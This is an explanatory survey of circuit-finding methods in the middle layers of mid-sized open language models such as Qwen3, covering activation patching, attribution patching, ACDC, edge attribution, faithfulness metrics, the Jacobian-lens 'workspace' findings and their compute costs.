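# Finding circuits in the middle layers of mid-sized open language models: methods, costs and transfer between versions

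## Layers, components and circuits

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It passes the text so far through a stack of layers, which produces a score for every possible next token. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the layers compute those scores. Much of it concerns circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's internal parts, and the connections between them, that causes a particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name or refusing a harmful request.

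To find a circuit, researchers must record the vectors inside a model as it runs, overwrite some of them and see how the output changes. Many methods also need gradients, which measure how far the output would shift if an internal number changed slightly. A paid interface to a closed model normally returns only text, so researchers outside the companies that build closed models work on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Qwen3 family from the Chinese company Alibaba is a typical example. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that all Qwen3 models are public under a permissive licence.

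### Inside a layer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B). Each layer then makes two additions to those vectors. The first comes from attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head assigns a weight to every token so far, combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The second comes from the MLP block, also called the feed-forward block, which handles each position separately. It expands the vector into a much larger set of numbers, the neurons, applies a non-linear function to them and projects the result back to the original width. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for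 each token in the vocabulary. From here on, "component" means one attention head or one MLP block.

The important word in that description is "adds". No component replaces the vector at a position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running vector the residual stream and described it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. At any position, just before the model computes its scores,

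final vector = token embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs.

If a head in layer 5 adds a vector to the residual stream, that vector is still one term of the sum at layer 30. A head in layer 30 reads the whole sum through its own input matrix, so it reads the layer-5 term too. Elhage and colleagues express this link as a "virtual weight", the product of the earlier component's output matrix and the later one's input matrix. Every pair of layers has such a link, however far apart they are.

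A link between two components through the residual stream does not mean that one affects the other. A single head works in a small subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to parts of the stream that do not overlap and have no effect on each other. A later component can also cancel what an earlier one wrote. Many neurons also share the stream. Elhage and colleagues estimate that the layers before the midpoint of a 50-layer model contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and that the layers after it contain as many again, which read from the stream. This is a large part of why researchers trace contributions back to individual components instead of reading the stream directly.

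Some newer open models differ from the standard layer design. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes the Qwen3.5 design as having three Gated DeltaNet layers before each layer of full attention. A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a compressed running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. The larger models in a family may also split each MLP block into many "experts" and use only a few per token. Qwen3's two models of this kind have 128 experts per layer and activate eight. Models with these changes still have the additive stream, but a count of "attention heads" no longer means quite the same thing. Most of the circuit literature concerns the older, uniform design.

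### Nodes and edges

Since all components write to one shared stream, a researcher can draw the model as a graph. Each component is a node, and an edge connects one node to another when the first's output forms part of the second's input. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, defined a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, and later work has mostly kept that definition. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) sets out the usual rule for the edges. A head receives an edge from every component in earlier layers. An MLP block receives the same edges, plus one from each head in its own layer, because attention comes before the MLP, and the output receives an edge from every component.

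Some methods select edges, and others select only nodes. Selected nodes need not form a connected path, so calling them a "subgraph" slightly overstates the result. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) say that they use "circuit" for a selected set of components and judge the set by how well it works.

The size of the search depends on what counts as a node. Researchers developed many of these methods on GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model from 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, which makes 156 nodes if every head and every MLP block counts as one. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) counts 10,296 possible edges between these nodes, including only edges that end at an attention head. (Each of the 12 heads in a layer receives 13 edges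 from every earlier layer, 12 from its heads and one from its MLP block. The 12 layers have 0 to 11 earlier layers, 66 in all, so the total is 12 × 13 × 66.) The paper also divides each edge into 64 finer channels, which gives 658,944 units.

The same arithmetic for three Qwen3 models appears below. The layer and head counts come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, and the MLP widths come from *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026).

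| Model | Layers (one MLP block each) | Attention heads | Edges ending at a head | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 448 | 102,816 | 172,032 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 1,152 | 665,280 | 350,208 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 1,152 | 665,280 | 442,368 |

Qwen3-8B has twice as many parameters as Qwen3-4B but the same number of components, 1,188. The extra parameters went mainly into wider vectors and wider MLP blocks, so each component is bigger and may well do more. The number of heads grows in the larger versions, to 1,600 at 14 billion parameters and 4,096 at 32 billion.

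Moving from components to neurons multiplies the number of units to test several hundredfold. The five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 components each, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. The direct way to test a unit is to intervene on it and run the model again. At one run per unit, Qwen3-8B needs 1,188 runs per prompt for its components and 442,368 for its MLP neurons alone. Treating token positions separately enlarges the graph further. With a copy of every node at each position, and separate edges for each head's query, key and value inputs, a short sentence gives about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B (*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, 2025).

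However, components may be too coarse, because one MLP block can serve many unrelated purposes. Some researchers therefore use a third kind of node, features that a separate network learns to extract from the model's activations.

Papers identify a single head by its layer and head numbers, which normally start at zero. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, writes L17.H17 for head 17 of layer 17 in Qwen3-8B, while others write 17.17.

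### Clean and corrupted prompts

To show that a component causes a behaviour, one needs a comparison that changes the behaviour and as little else as possible. The standard example is a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to ...", a competent model continues with "Mary". The full rule is to give whichever of the two names occurs only once.

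That sentence is the clean prompt. A corrupted prompt changes only the detail that decides the answer. In "Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a bag to ...", the right continuation is "John". Because the two prompts have the same grammar and length, any difference between the two runs inside the model must come from the repeated name. Activation patching, the basic tool of the field, copies a component's value from one run into the other and measures how the answer changes. The usual measure is the logit difference, here the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of this type and found an average logit difference of 3.56, with the right name scoring higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

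They then traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred before. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 then steer later heads away from the repeated name, and three heads in layers 9 and 10 copy the remaining name to the output. Few circuits have been described as fully since.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If a random new name replaces one of the originals, the experiment isolates whatever makes the model prefer the right name to a random one, not how it chooses between Mary and John. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, in which no answer is right, rather than swapping the names. Corruptions for other tasks include different numbers in a sum and the same multiple-choice options in another order.

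### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

A part of the model is necessary for a behaviour if removing it impairs the behaviour, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour on its own.

"Removing" a component means giving it an uninformative output. The crudest method sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value, and they used that average instead. Mueller and colleagues take the value from the corrupted prompt, which has the advantage of being a value the model actually produces on some input. The choice may matter less than these differences suggest. When Li and Subramani repeated their component-level experiments with averages instead of zeros, the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97 in their main setting.

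A necessity test also needs a control, because any model will fail at everything if enough of it is removed. Li and Subramani therefore compare the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing a random set of components of the same size and with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, and count only the excess.

Both tests are less demanding for a single head than for a whole circuit. On the IOI task, the necessity test would run the clean prompt with one head's value taken from the corrupted prompt and check whether the preference for "Mary" shrinks. The sufficiency test would put the head's clean value into the corrupted run and check whether the answer moves towards "Mary". Frank uses both tests in this form and warns that a head can pass them without determining the model's answer by itself, so "sufficient" is a much weaker claim about one head than about a whole circuit.

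Faithfulness puts a number on the sufficiency of a whole circuit. It is the share of the model's performance that remains when only the circuit is left intact. In the version that Mueller and colleagues use,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the performance measure, usually the logit difference, M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit removed, and ∅ is the model with every component removed. Say the full model scores 4 on the IOI sentences, the circuit alone scores 3, and the model with every component removed scores −1, a slight preference for the wrong name. Then f = (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 4/5 = 0.8. The circuit recovers 80 per cent of the distance between the empty model and the full one. A value of 0 means that it recovers nothing and a value of 1 that it matches the full model.

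Two published faithfulness figures may not be comparable. If the corruption had been harsher and the empty model had scored −4, a circuit that still scored 3 would have f = 7/8, or 0.875, even though it explained the model no better. Wang and colleagues did not use the empty model in their calculation. Their IOI circuit fell short of the full model by 0.46 out of 3.56, which they reported as 87 per cent of full performance. f can also exceed 1. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the right name less likely, and a circuit that omits such heads can outscore the full model. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two scores over a range of circuit sizes, one that rewards high f and one that penalises any distance from 1.

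A faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they knocked out all the heads that copy the name to the output, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads, nearly idle until then, took over the copying. By the same logic, if any model has two parallel mechanisms for one job, a circuit containing only one of them is faithful but incomplete. Their own circuit failed the hardest test of completeness, which searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model most differently. The gap reached 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

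### Layer blocks, mid-depth and mid-sized models

The word "circuit" has a second use, mostly among people who modify open models to improve them. The blogger dnhkng, in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, applies it to a run of consecutive whole layers that seem to work as a unit, because the model scores better when it runs them twice. One such run is layers 26 to 33 of the 64 in Qwen3.5-27B. This is very different from the circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small. Eight consecutive layers of Qwen3-8B would include all 264 components in those layers, whatever each one does. The evidence is also different, since a higher score from a second pass does not show which behaviours depend on the first. "Layer block" is a better name for a run of whole layers, and "circuit" below always means a sparse set of components.

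Both lines of work have drawn attention to the middle layers. Mid-depth here means roughly 30 to 70 per cent of the way through a model's layers, or about layers 11 to 25 in a 36-layer model and 19 to 45 in a 64-layer model. These limits are a convention, and models have no visible boundary at either point.

Mid-sized means roughly 2 to 70 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues note that most direct circuit discovery has stayed at around 8 billion parameters or fewer. One of the rare exceptions they cite is a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind developed but never released.

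## What the middle layers do

Testing every component of a model on every prompt is slow, so it helps to know first which layers are worth searching. Researchers can compare the residual stream at different layers, translate it into tokens, delete or swap whole layers, or measure how much of the model's computation at each depth is necessary for a prediction. Most of these methods show that the first and last layers differ from the rest, but their results are less consistent for the layers in between.

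### Comparing layers and reading them as tokens

The simplest comparison is the cosine similarity between the vectors at one token position before and after a layer. A cosine near 1 means the layer hardly changed the vector's direction. But each layer only adds to a running sum, so vectors from neighbouring layers tend to be similar whatever the layers compute, and a small addition can still determine the model's answer.

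Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a less direct way to compare layers. For each layer, it takes the vectors for a fixed set of inputs, such as 1,000 prompts, and tabulates how similar each pair of vectors is. It then scores how closely the tables for two layers match, from 0 to 1. On a chart of the scores for all pairs of layers, a run of layers that organise information in the same way appears as a square block.

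Neither measure reveals what the vectors contain. The logit lens gives a rough answer by applying the model's last step early. It takes h, the residual stream at some layer, and computes

softmax(W_U · norm(h)),

where norm is the model's final rescaling step, W_U is the matrix that gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words for that layer. The method works well in late layers and worse in early ones, which may use other directions for the same concept. A variant called the tuned lens trains a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final output. However, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer and miss the steps on the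 way.

### Deleting and swapping layers

To delete a layer, a researcher skips it, and the residual stream passes unchanged to the next one. Vedang Lad and colleagues tried this in 2024. They found that middle layers are remarkably robust to deletion while early and late layers remain critical, according to the summary by Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*

Lad and colleagues proposed that a model works through four "stages of inference". Roughly, the first layers join word pieces into words and names (detokenization), and the next ones build up more abstract information about them (feature engineering). Later layers turn that information into candidate next tokens (prediction ensembling), and the last few adjust the scores (residual calibration).

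Results from swapping layers are less uniform. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models to answer logic questions with "true", "false" or "unknown", then overwrote one layer's output with another's and measured the change in the right answer's score. In GPT-2 small and a Gemma model, the middle layers were the distinctive ones. In a DeepSeek model, layers became more interchangeable when the prompt contained reasoning rules. Chauhan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, in which swapping middle layers did little harm on general tasks but worsened performance on mathematics and logical reasoning.

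### Why a deletable layer may not be idle

The first problem with deletion tests, as the result from Sun and colleagues suggests, is that their outcome depends on what one measures. Much ordinary text is easy to predict. If a layer is essential for 2 per cent of tokens and irrelevant to the rest, deleting it lowers average next-token accuracy by at most two points, even if it is the only layer that can do a certain kind of reasoning.

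The second problem is compensation, as when other heads took over the copying in the IOI task. Layers can also compensate for each other. If either of two neighbouring layers can perform a function, each looks dispensable when only that layer is removed, even though removing both would disrupt the function.

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, show that setting part of a model to zero can be a misleading test of whether the model uses it. They studied a purpose-built model of 6.9 million parameters, in which they knew every route that information could take. One module stored who held each object, another stored where each person was, and the two could communicate only through a shared channel. Cutting the channel lowered accuracy by 69 to 78 points on questions that needed both modules. In a variant with a second route between the modules, setting the channel to zero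 made it look nearly unnecessary. But when He and Wu replaced a message in the channel with one from a different input, the answer changed to match, which showed that the model was still using the channel.

Replacing a value with a different, meaningful one can reveal a dependence that deletion hides. Deletion can also make a layer seem more specific to a behaviour than it is. Removing the first layer ruins almost everything because all later layers rely on its output, but this does not show that any particular behaviour is located there.

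### How much computation a prediction needs

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest part of a model that could reproduce its predictions, rather than removing one layer at a time. They studied ten open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 Wikipedia passages of about 40 words each. Their graph of each model is much finer than the component graph because it splits each head's output by the token the information came from. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and a 100-token input, its graph has about 5 million edges.

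The method scores each edge by the size of the vector it carries, as a share of everything that enters the same node. It starts at the last token in the last layer and works backwards, always adding the highest-scoring edge within reach, until it has used up a fixed budget. It then sets all other edges to zero and compares the model's new predictions with the original ones. The error is the total variation distance,

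δ = ½ Σ |P(v) − P′(v)|,

where P(v) and P′(v) are the probabilities of token v in the full and the reduced model, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 when the two agree exactly and 1 when they have no probable token in common.

About 0.1 per cent of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token. In Qwen3-14B-Base, the first and early-middle layers supplied 80 per cent of the edges in this small core. With 1 per cent of the edges, the reduced models recovered the top 40 to 60 per cent of the probability. Adding more edges improved recovery slowly, and these edges came increasingly from later layers and from attention heads. Kervadec and colleagues relate the core to the first two of Lad's stages and the slow refinement to the last two. This would mean that the middle layers contribute to both. It would also help explain why some deletions do so little damage,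 since a prediction refined by many small adjustments can tolerate the loss of a few.

Earlier in 2026, the same group had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Sparse or Dense?*, which reports that computation in 13 models was generally dense, with error falling roughly linearly as the subgraph grew. In OLMo2-7B, a subgraph with 30 per cent of the edges recovered at most the top 20 per cent of the probability. Both papers include that model, so the difference must be largely due to the method. The earlier method kept every reachable edge whose vector exceeded a fixed size, which favours parts of the model where all vectors are large, while the later method ranks each edge against its direct competitors.

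The later result is more informative because a small subgraph that works shows that a small one can be enough, whereas a failure may only mean that the search selected the wrong subgraph. However, the size of a vector is not the same as its causal effect, and Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that setting edges to zero can push a model into states it never normally enters. Their profile also describes average text, and a particular behaviour may have a very different profile.

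### Recall and reasoning

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) concludes that early and middle layers mainly support the recall of facts and deeper layers support reasoning. The abstract describes this pattern as consistent across the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral families. But the paper reports experiments only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its conclusion lists Llama and Mistral as future work.

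Fartale and colleagues used a test set of 30 recall questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and 30 reasoning questions, including puzzles in which the model must work out an unfamiliar language's grammar from translated sentences. For each of the 28 layers, they compared quantities such as activation size and how widely the attention heads spread their attention. They describe layers 0 to 6 as recall layers, 7 to 16 as mixed and 17 to 27 as reasoning layers.

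The researchers' own consistency check does not fit this description well. When they repeated the analysis on five splits of the data, only layers 1, 2 and 18 reliably came out as reasoning layers, while the reliable recall layers included 17, 19 and 25. The measurements may also reflect the form of the prompts, since a puzzle with several translated sentences is much longer than a question about a capital city and gives the heads more to attend to.

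The intervention results are better evidence. Disabling the recall components lowered recall accuracy by 15 per cent and reasoning accuracy by 2 per cent. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning accuracy by 14 per cent and recall accuracy by 3 per cent. Removing random components of equal size lowered both by about 2 per cent. These results suggest that the two kinds of question depend on partly different components, but they don't show that those components are neatly sorted by depth. There were also only 30 questions of each kind, so a 15 per cent drop is at most about five questions.

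### Anthropic's "workspace"

The most detailed account of the middle layers so far is the one by Gurnee and colleagues, who studied Anthropic's closed Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They replaced the logit lens with a Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that records how a small change in each number of one vector would alter each number of another. For every layer ℓ they computed

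J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same or a later position t′. The average runs over positions and over 1,000 prompts. The readout is then softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)), which reduces to the logit lens if J_ℓ leaves h unchanged.

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream. Moving an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to write "spider" now or later. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of vectors that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

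Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The word "spider" appears in the readout at intermediate layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" component with an equivalent "ant" component changed the answer to 6. On 50 questions with a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

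The J-space never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the residual stream. To test whether the rest mattered as much, the researchers derived a direction for each hidden step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder, though it was much larger, did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed.

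They also removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a range of layers. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly fell, and most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed little. Deletion tests can therefore be misleading, because a part of the model that seems dispensable on average text may be essential for a certain kind of task.

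The name "workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. For circuit research, the relevant claim is that many components read from and write to the same directions. Gurnee and colleagues place this activity between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the model. In a 36-layer model, that would be roughly layers 14 to 33, so the "middle" extends well past mid-depth. A CKA comparison of the lens directions shows three blocks, and these layers form the long central one.

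Gurnee and colleagues point out that those boundaries could be artefacts of the lens, which may fail to read early layers. An experiment without the lens supports the lower boundary. The researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the model's internal state followed the blend smoothly, but from about 38 per cent of depth it jumped to one country or the other.

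### Replications on open models

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to review the work. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) includes a replication with two colleagues on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers. Nanda thought the core claims held up, but the detailed results were mixed. Swapping lens directions had a weak effect on what the model reported thinking of. The CKA blocks were blurrier than Anthropic's, with two or three overlapping bands instead of one. Experiments on planning rhymes and on multi-step arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimenter error or because Qwen is a weaker model.

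Results also differed on questions with a hidden step. If a model first works out "spider" and then "8", then at some layers swapping the animal should work better than swapping the number. Anthropic found such layers, but in Qwen swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris are too closely related inside the model for swaps to separate the two steps.

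Other work on open models finds important information outside the J-space. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the J-space records who did what to whom in Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. A simple classifier could read the roles almost perfectly from the full residual stream, but it did worse from the J-space than from a random subspace of the same size. Steering along a fitted role direction changed which person two of the three models named, so a direction can change a model's answer without being what the model uses to work it out. Removing the most active lens directions specifically impaired role handling in only one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT.

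*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a starker case in Llama-3.1-8B, which accepted in 46.7 per cent of cases at baseline. Swapping the J-space part of its state in layers 19 to 30 left the rate between 45.0 and 46.7 per cent, while swapping the rest of that state reduced it to zero.

The lens may also be less reliable on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, even after the author refitted it on 150 text sequences.

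It is also not very surprising that lens directions steer the output. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow and Qian, 2026) shows that the method favours directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer, stay roughly constant across token positions and act consistently in different contexts. The more substantial finding is that some of these directions carry intermediate reasoning steps. The evidence for that is strong in Claude and much patchier in open models of the sizes most circuit researchers use.

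### From a depth profile to a search

Using a depth profile to restrict the search to the middle layers still leaves roughly half the model to test, and it can miss part of the circuit. In Qwen3-8B, the mid-depth layers, about 11 to 25, contain 495 of the 1,188 components, and Anthropic's wider range would include about 660. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, a search confined to mid-depth would have found the heads that influence the choice but not the later heads that produce the answer.

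Lenses are a sensible first step because fitting one takes little data. Nanda used 25 short prompts to fit one for Qwen3.6-27B, and Anthropic's own tests suggest that 10 are almost as good as 1,000. A lens can suggest which intermediate concepts to look for and the layers where they appear. But as Nanda notes, it shows which variables a model stores and shows little about how the model computes them. If "spider" appears at some layer of Qwen3-8B, any of that layer's 32 heads or its MLP block could have written it, or an earlier layer could have written it in a form that the lens did not detect. Researchers have to intervene on the components to find out which one did.

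## Scoring components by patching and by gradients

Activation patching can score each head and MLP block in turn, but this takes very many runs in a mid-sized model. Most circuit searches therefore start from a gradient-based estimate of the same score, which takes hundreds of times less compute but is sometimes badly wrong.

### Patching one component

On the IOI task, a test of one attention head has four steps.

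1. Run the model on the clean prompt, for which "Mary" is the right answer, and record the logit difference.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of every component.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the value saved from the corrupted run. All later layers then recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream.
4. Record the new logit difference and subtract the old one.

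The result is the head's effect,

Δ = L(a′) − L(a),

where a is the head's clean output, a′ is its corrupted output, and L is the logit difference on the clean prompt when the head has the output in brackets. If the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and 2.0 in the patched run, Δ is −1.5. This covers both what the head adds to the final scores itself and what it does through later components. (Direct logit attribution, a cheaper calculation, covers only the direct part.)

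Researchers repeat steps 3 and 4 for each component and average the effects over many prompt pairs. They run steps 1 and 2 only once per pair, so each further component adds one forward pass per pair.

### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

"Noising" tests whether a single component is necessary by putting a corrupted value into a clean run, while "denoising" tests whether it is sufficient by restoring a clean value in a corrupted run. *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025) uses denoising to study how a model judges whether a document is relevant to a search query. The model answers "yes" on the clean prompt, and the experiment tests which modules, when restored, make it answer "yes" on the corrupted prompt.

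The two directions can give opposite results for the same head. Suppose two heads both signal that "John" occurs twice, and later layers need the signal from only one of them. Noising one head changes nothing because the other still works, but denoising one head restores the answer. If the later layers need both signals, noising either head breaks the behaviour, and denoising either one alone does nothing. A search that uses only one direction can therefore miss heads that matter.

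The kind of corruption also affects which layers stand out. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares two ways to corrupt a factual prompt in GPT-2 Large: adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, and replacing the name with another. The important MLP blocks appeared more concentrated in the early-middle layers with noise than with name replacement. A peak near the middle of a model may therefore be partly due to the kind of corruption used.

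For many behaviours, a good pair of prompts is hard to construct. On the IOI task, changing one name reverses the answer, but a few changed words rarely make a relevant document irrelevant. The more the two prompts differ, the harder it is to tell which difference a component responds to.

### What exact patching costs

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each. Patching its 1,188 components one by one over 1,000 prompt pairs takes 1,188,000 forward passes. The clean and corrupted runs add 2,000, for a total of about 1.2 million. At an assumed 50 short prompts a second, that is between six and seven hours of computing. Patching the model's 442,368 MLP neurons one by one would take more than 100 days at the same speed.

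The total rises if the model must write a long answer after each patch. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports such an experiment on four model sizes, with up to 4,096 tokens generated per patch. The researchers patched activations only while the model read the prompt, because reapplying the patch at each new token would have contaminated the rest of the answer. They patched a layer's whole attention output rather than single heads, along with its MLP output and the residual stream. Even so, the work took from a few hours for a 1.7-billion-parameter model to roughly a day for a larger one, on a single A100-class GPU.

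Most circuit studies avoid this computation by measuring only the next token, which restricts them to behaviours that show up in one word or one option letter.

### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates Δ without running the patched model. Write δ = a′ − a for the change that the patch would make to a component's output. For a small change, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

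L(a + δ) ≈ L(a) + δ · ∇L(a),

and therefore

Δ ≈ δ · ∇L(a).

Here ∇L(a) is the gradient, the list of rates at which L changes with each number in the component's output. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, a head whose output has only two numbers might give (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1.5) on the corrupted one, so δ is (−2, 0.5). If the gradient is (0.6, 0.4), the estimated effect is −2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = −1.0.

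A backward pass, the standard procedure for computing gradients, starts at L and works back towards the input, producing the gradient for every intermediate value along the way. Each prompt pair therefore needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components the model has. For 1,000 pairs, that is 2,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the estimate requires about as much as 4,000 forward passes, or roughly a 300th of the computation needed for exact patching.

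### Scoring connections

A component's score does not show which later components use its output. Path patching, the method used to find the original IOI circuit, tests one route at a time by changing what a "sender" passes to a chosen "receiver" and measuring the effect on the answer. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) explain in *APP* that the search begins with the final logits as the receiver and all heads as possible senders. Heads with a large effect become the next receivers, and the search moves back to earlier layers.

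This is slow because each new receiver requires another round of tests. Andersen and colleagues shortened the search by first discarding heads that looked unimportant. Part of their filter scores a head by the size of its weights and by how much its activations differ between clean and corrupted prompts. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, the filter removed an average of 56 per cent of heads and cut running time by 60 to 93 per cent. The resulting circuits preserved about 70 per cent of the models' performance, compared with 76 per cent for the full search. In Qwen2.5-7B, they included only 40 to 74 per cent of the heads that the full search selected, depending on the task.

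ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery, 2023) automates the search over edges. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, replacing the value on one edge at a time with its corrupted version. If the output hardly changes, ACDC permanently deletes that edge before moving on to the next.

This takes a lot of compute because there are so many edges. If each head has one input, the 36-layer model has 689,599 edges. The earlier table gives 665,280 because it leaves out edges from the token embeddings and edges that end at an MLP block or the output. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) estimate two forward passes per edge, which makes about 1.4 million passes for a single prompt pair. They also treat each head's query, key and value inputs separately, which would raise the total to about 2 million edges and 4 million passes.

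Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the gradient estimate to edges instead. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores the edge from component u to component v as

(u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (gradient of L at v's input).

EAP gets all the outputs from two forward passes and all the gradients from one backward pass, so it can score every edge without running the model again. It then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

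| Method, for one prompt pair in the 36-layer model | Units scored | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 1,188 components | 1,190 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 1,188 components | 2 | 1 |
| ACDC, one input per head | 689,599 edges | about 1.4 million | 0 |
| ACDC, separate query, key and value inputs | 2,022,463 edges | about 4 million | 0 |
| EAP | all edges | 2 | 1 |

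The measured gap is just as wide. Wu and Barez ran ACDC and EAP on a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large, using one A100 GPU. ACDC took about five hours and EAP took less than ten seconds. By their count, GPT-2 Large has about 811,000 edges, so five hours corresponds to roughly 90 forward passes a second.

A third approach, edge pruning, gives each edge an adjustable number between 0 (off) and 1 (on), then uses gradient descent to find settings that keep the output close to the full model's while turning off a required share of edges. The model's own weights stay fixed. Because training adjusts all the edges together, it can preserve a group of edges that matter only in combination. Each circuit needs its own training run. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) note in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* that earlier researchers applied edge pruning to CodeLlama-13B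 by spreading the work over several GPUs.

### Where the estimates fail

Attribution patching assumes that the gradient, which is the slope at one point, stays the same all the way from the clean value to the corrupted one. Syed and colleagues tested this assumption on edges in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the exact effects, which were typically about half as large as the estimates. For the edges with the worst estimates, they moved the value gradually from clean to corrupted. The effect rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the total.

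A gradient estimate can also be too small. A head may attend so strongly to one token that a slight change in its inputs makes almost no difference, even though a full patch would redirect its attention to another token. The gradient is then close to zero while the true effect is large. Estimates are also unreliable when a component pushes the answer one way directly and the other way through later components. The two gradients nearly cancel, so a small error in either can be larger than their sum.

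János Kramár and colleagues designed AtP* in 2024 to correct these two failures, and tested it on models up to Pythia-12B. For changes to a head's queries and keys, AtP* recalculates the attention weights exactly instead of relying on their gradient. To expose cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute scores. A 36-layer model would need about 36 backward passes per prompt pair instead of one, but this still takes far less compute than patching all its neurons.

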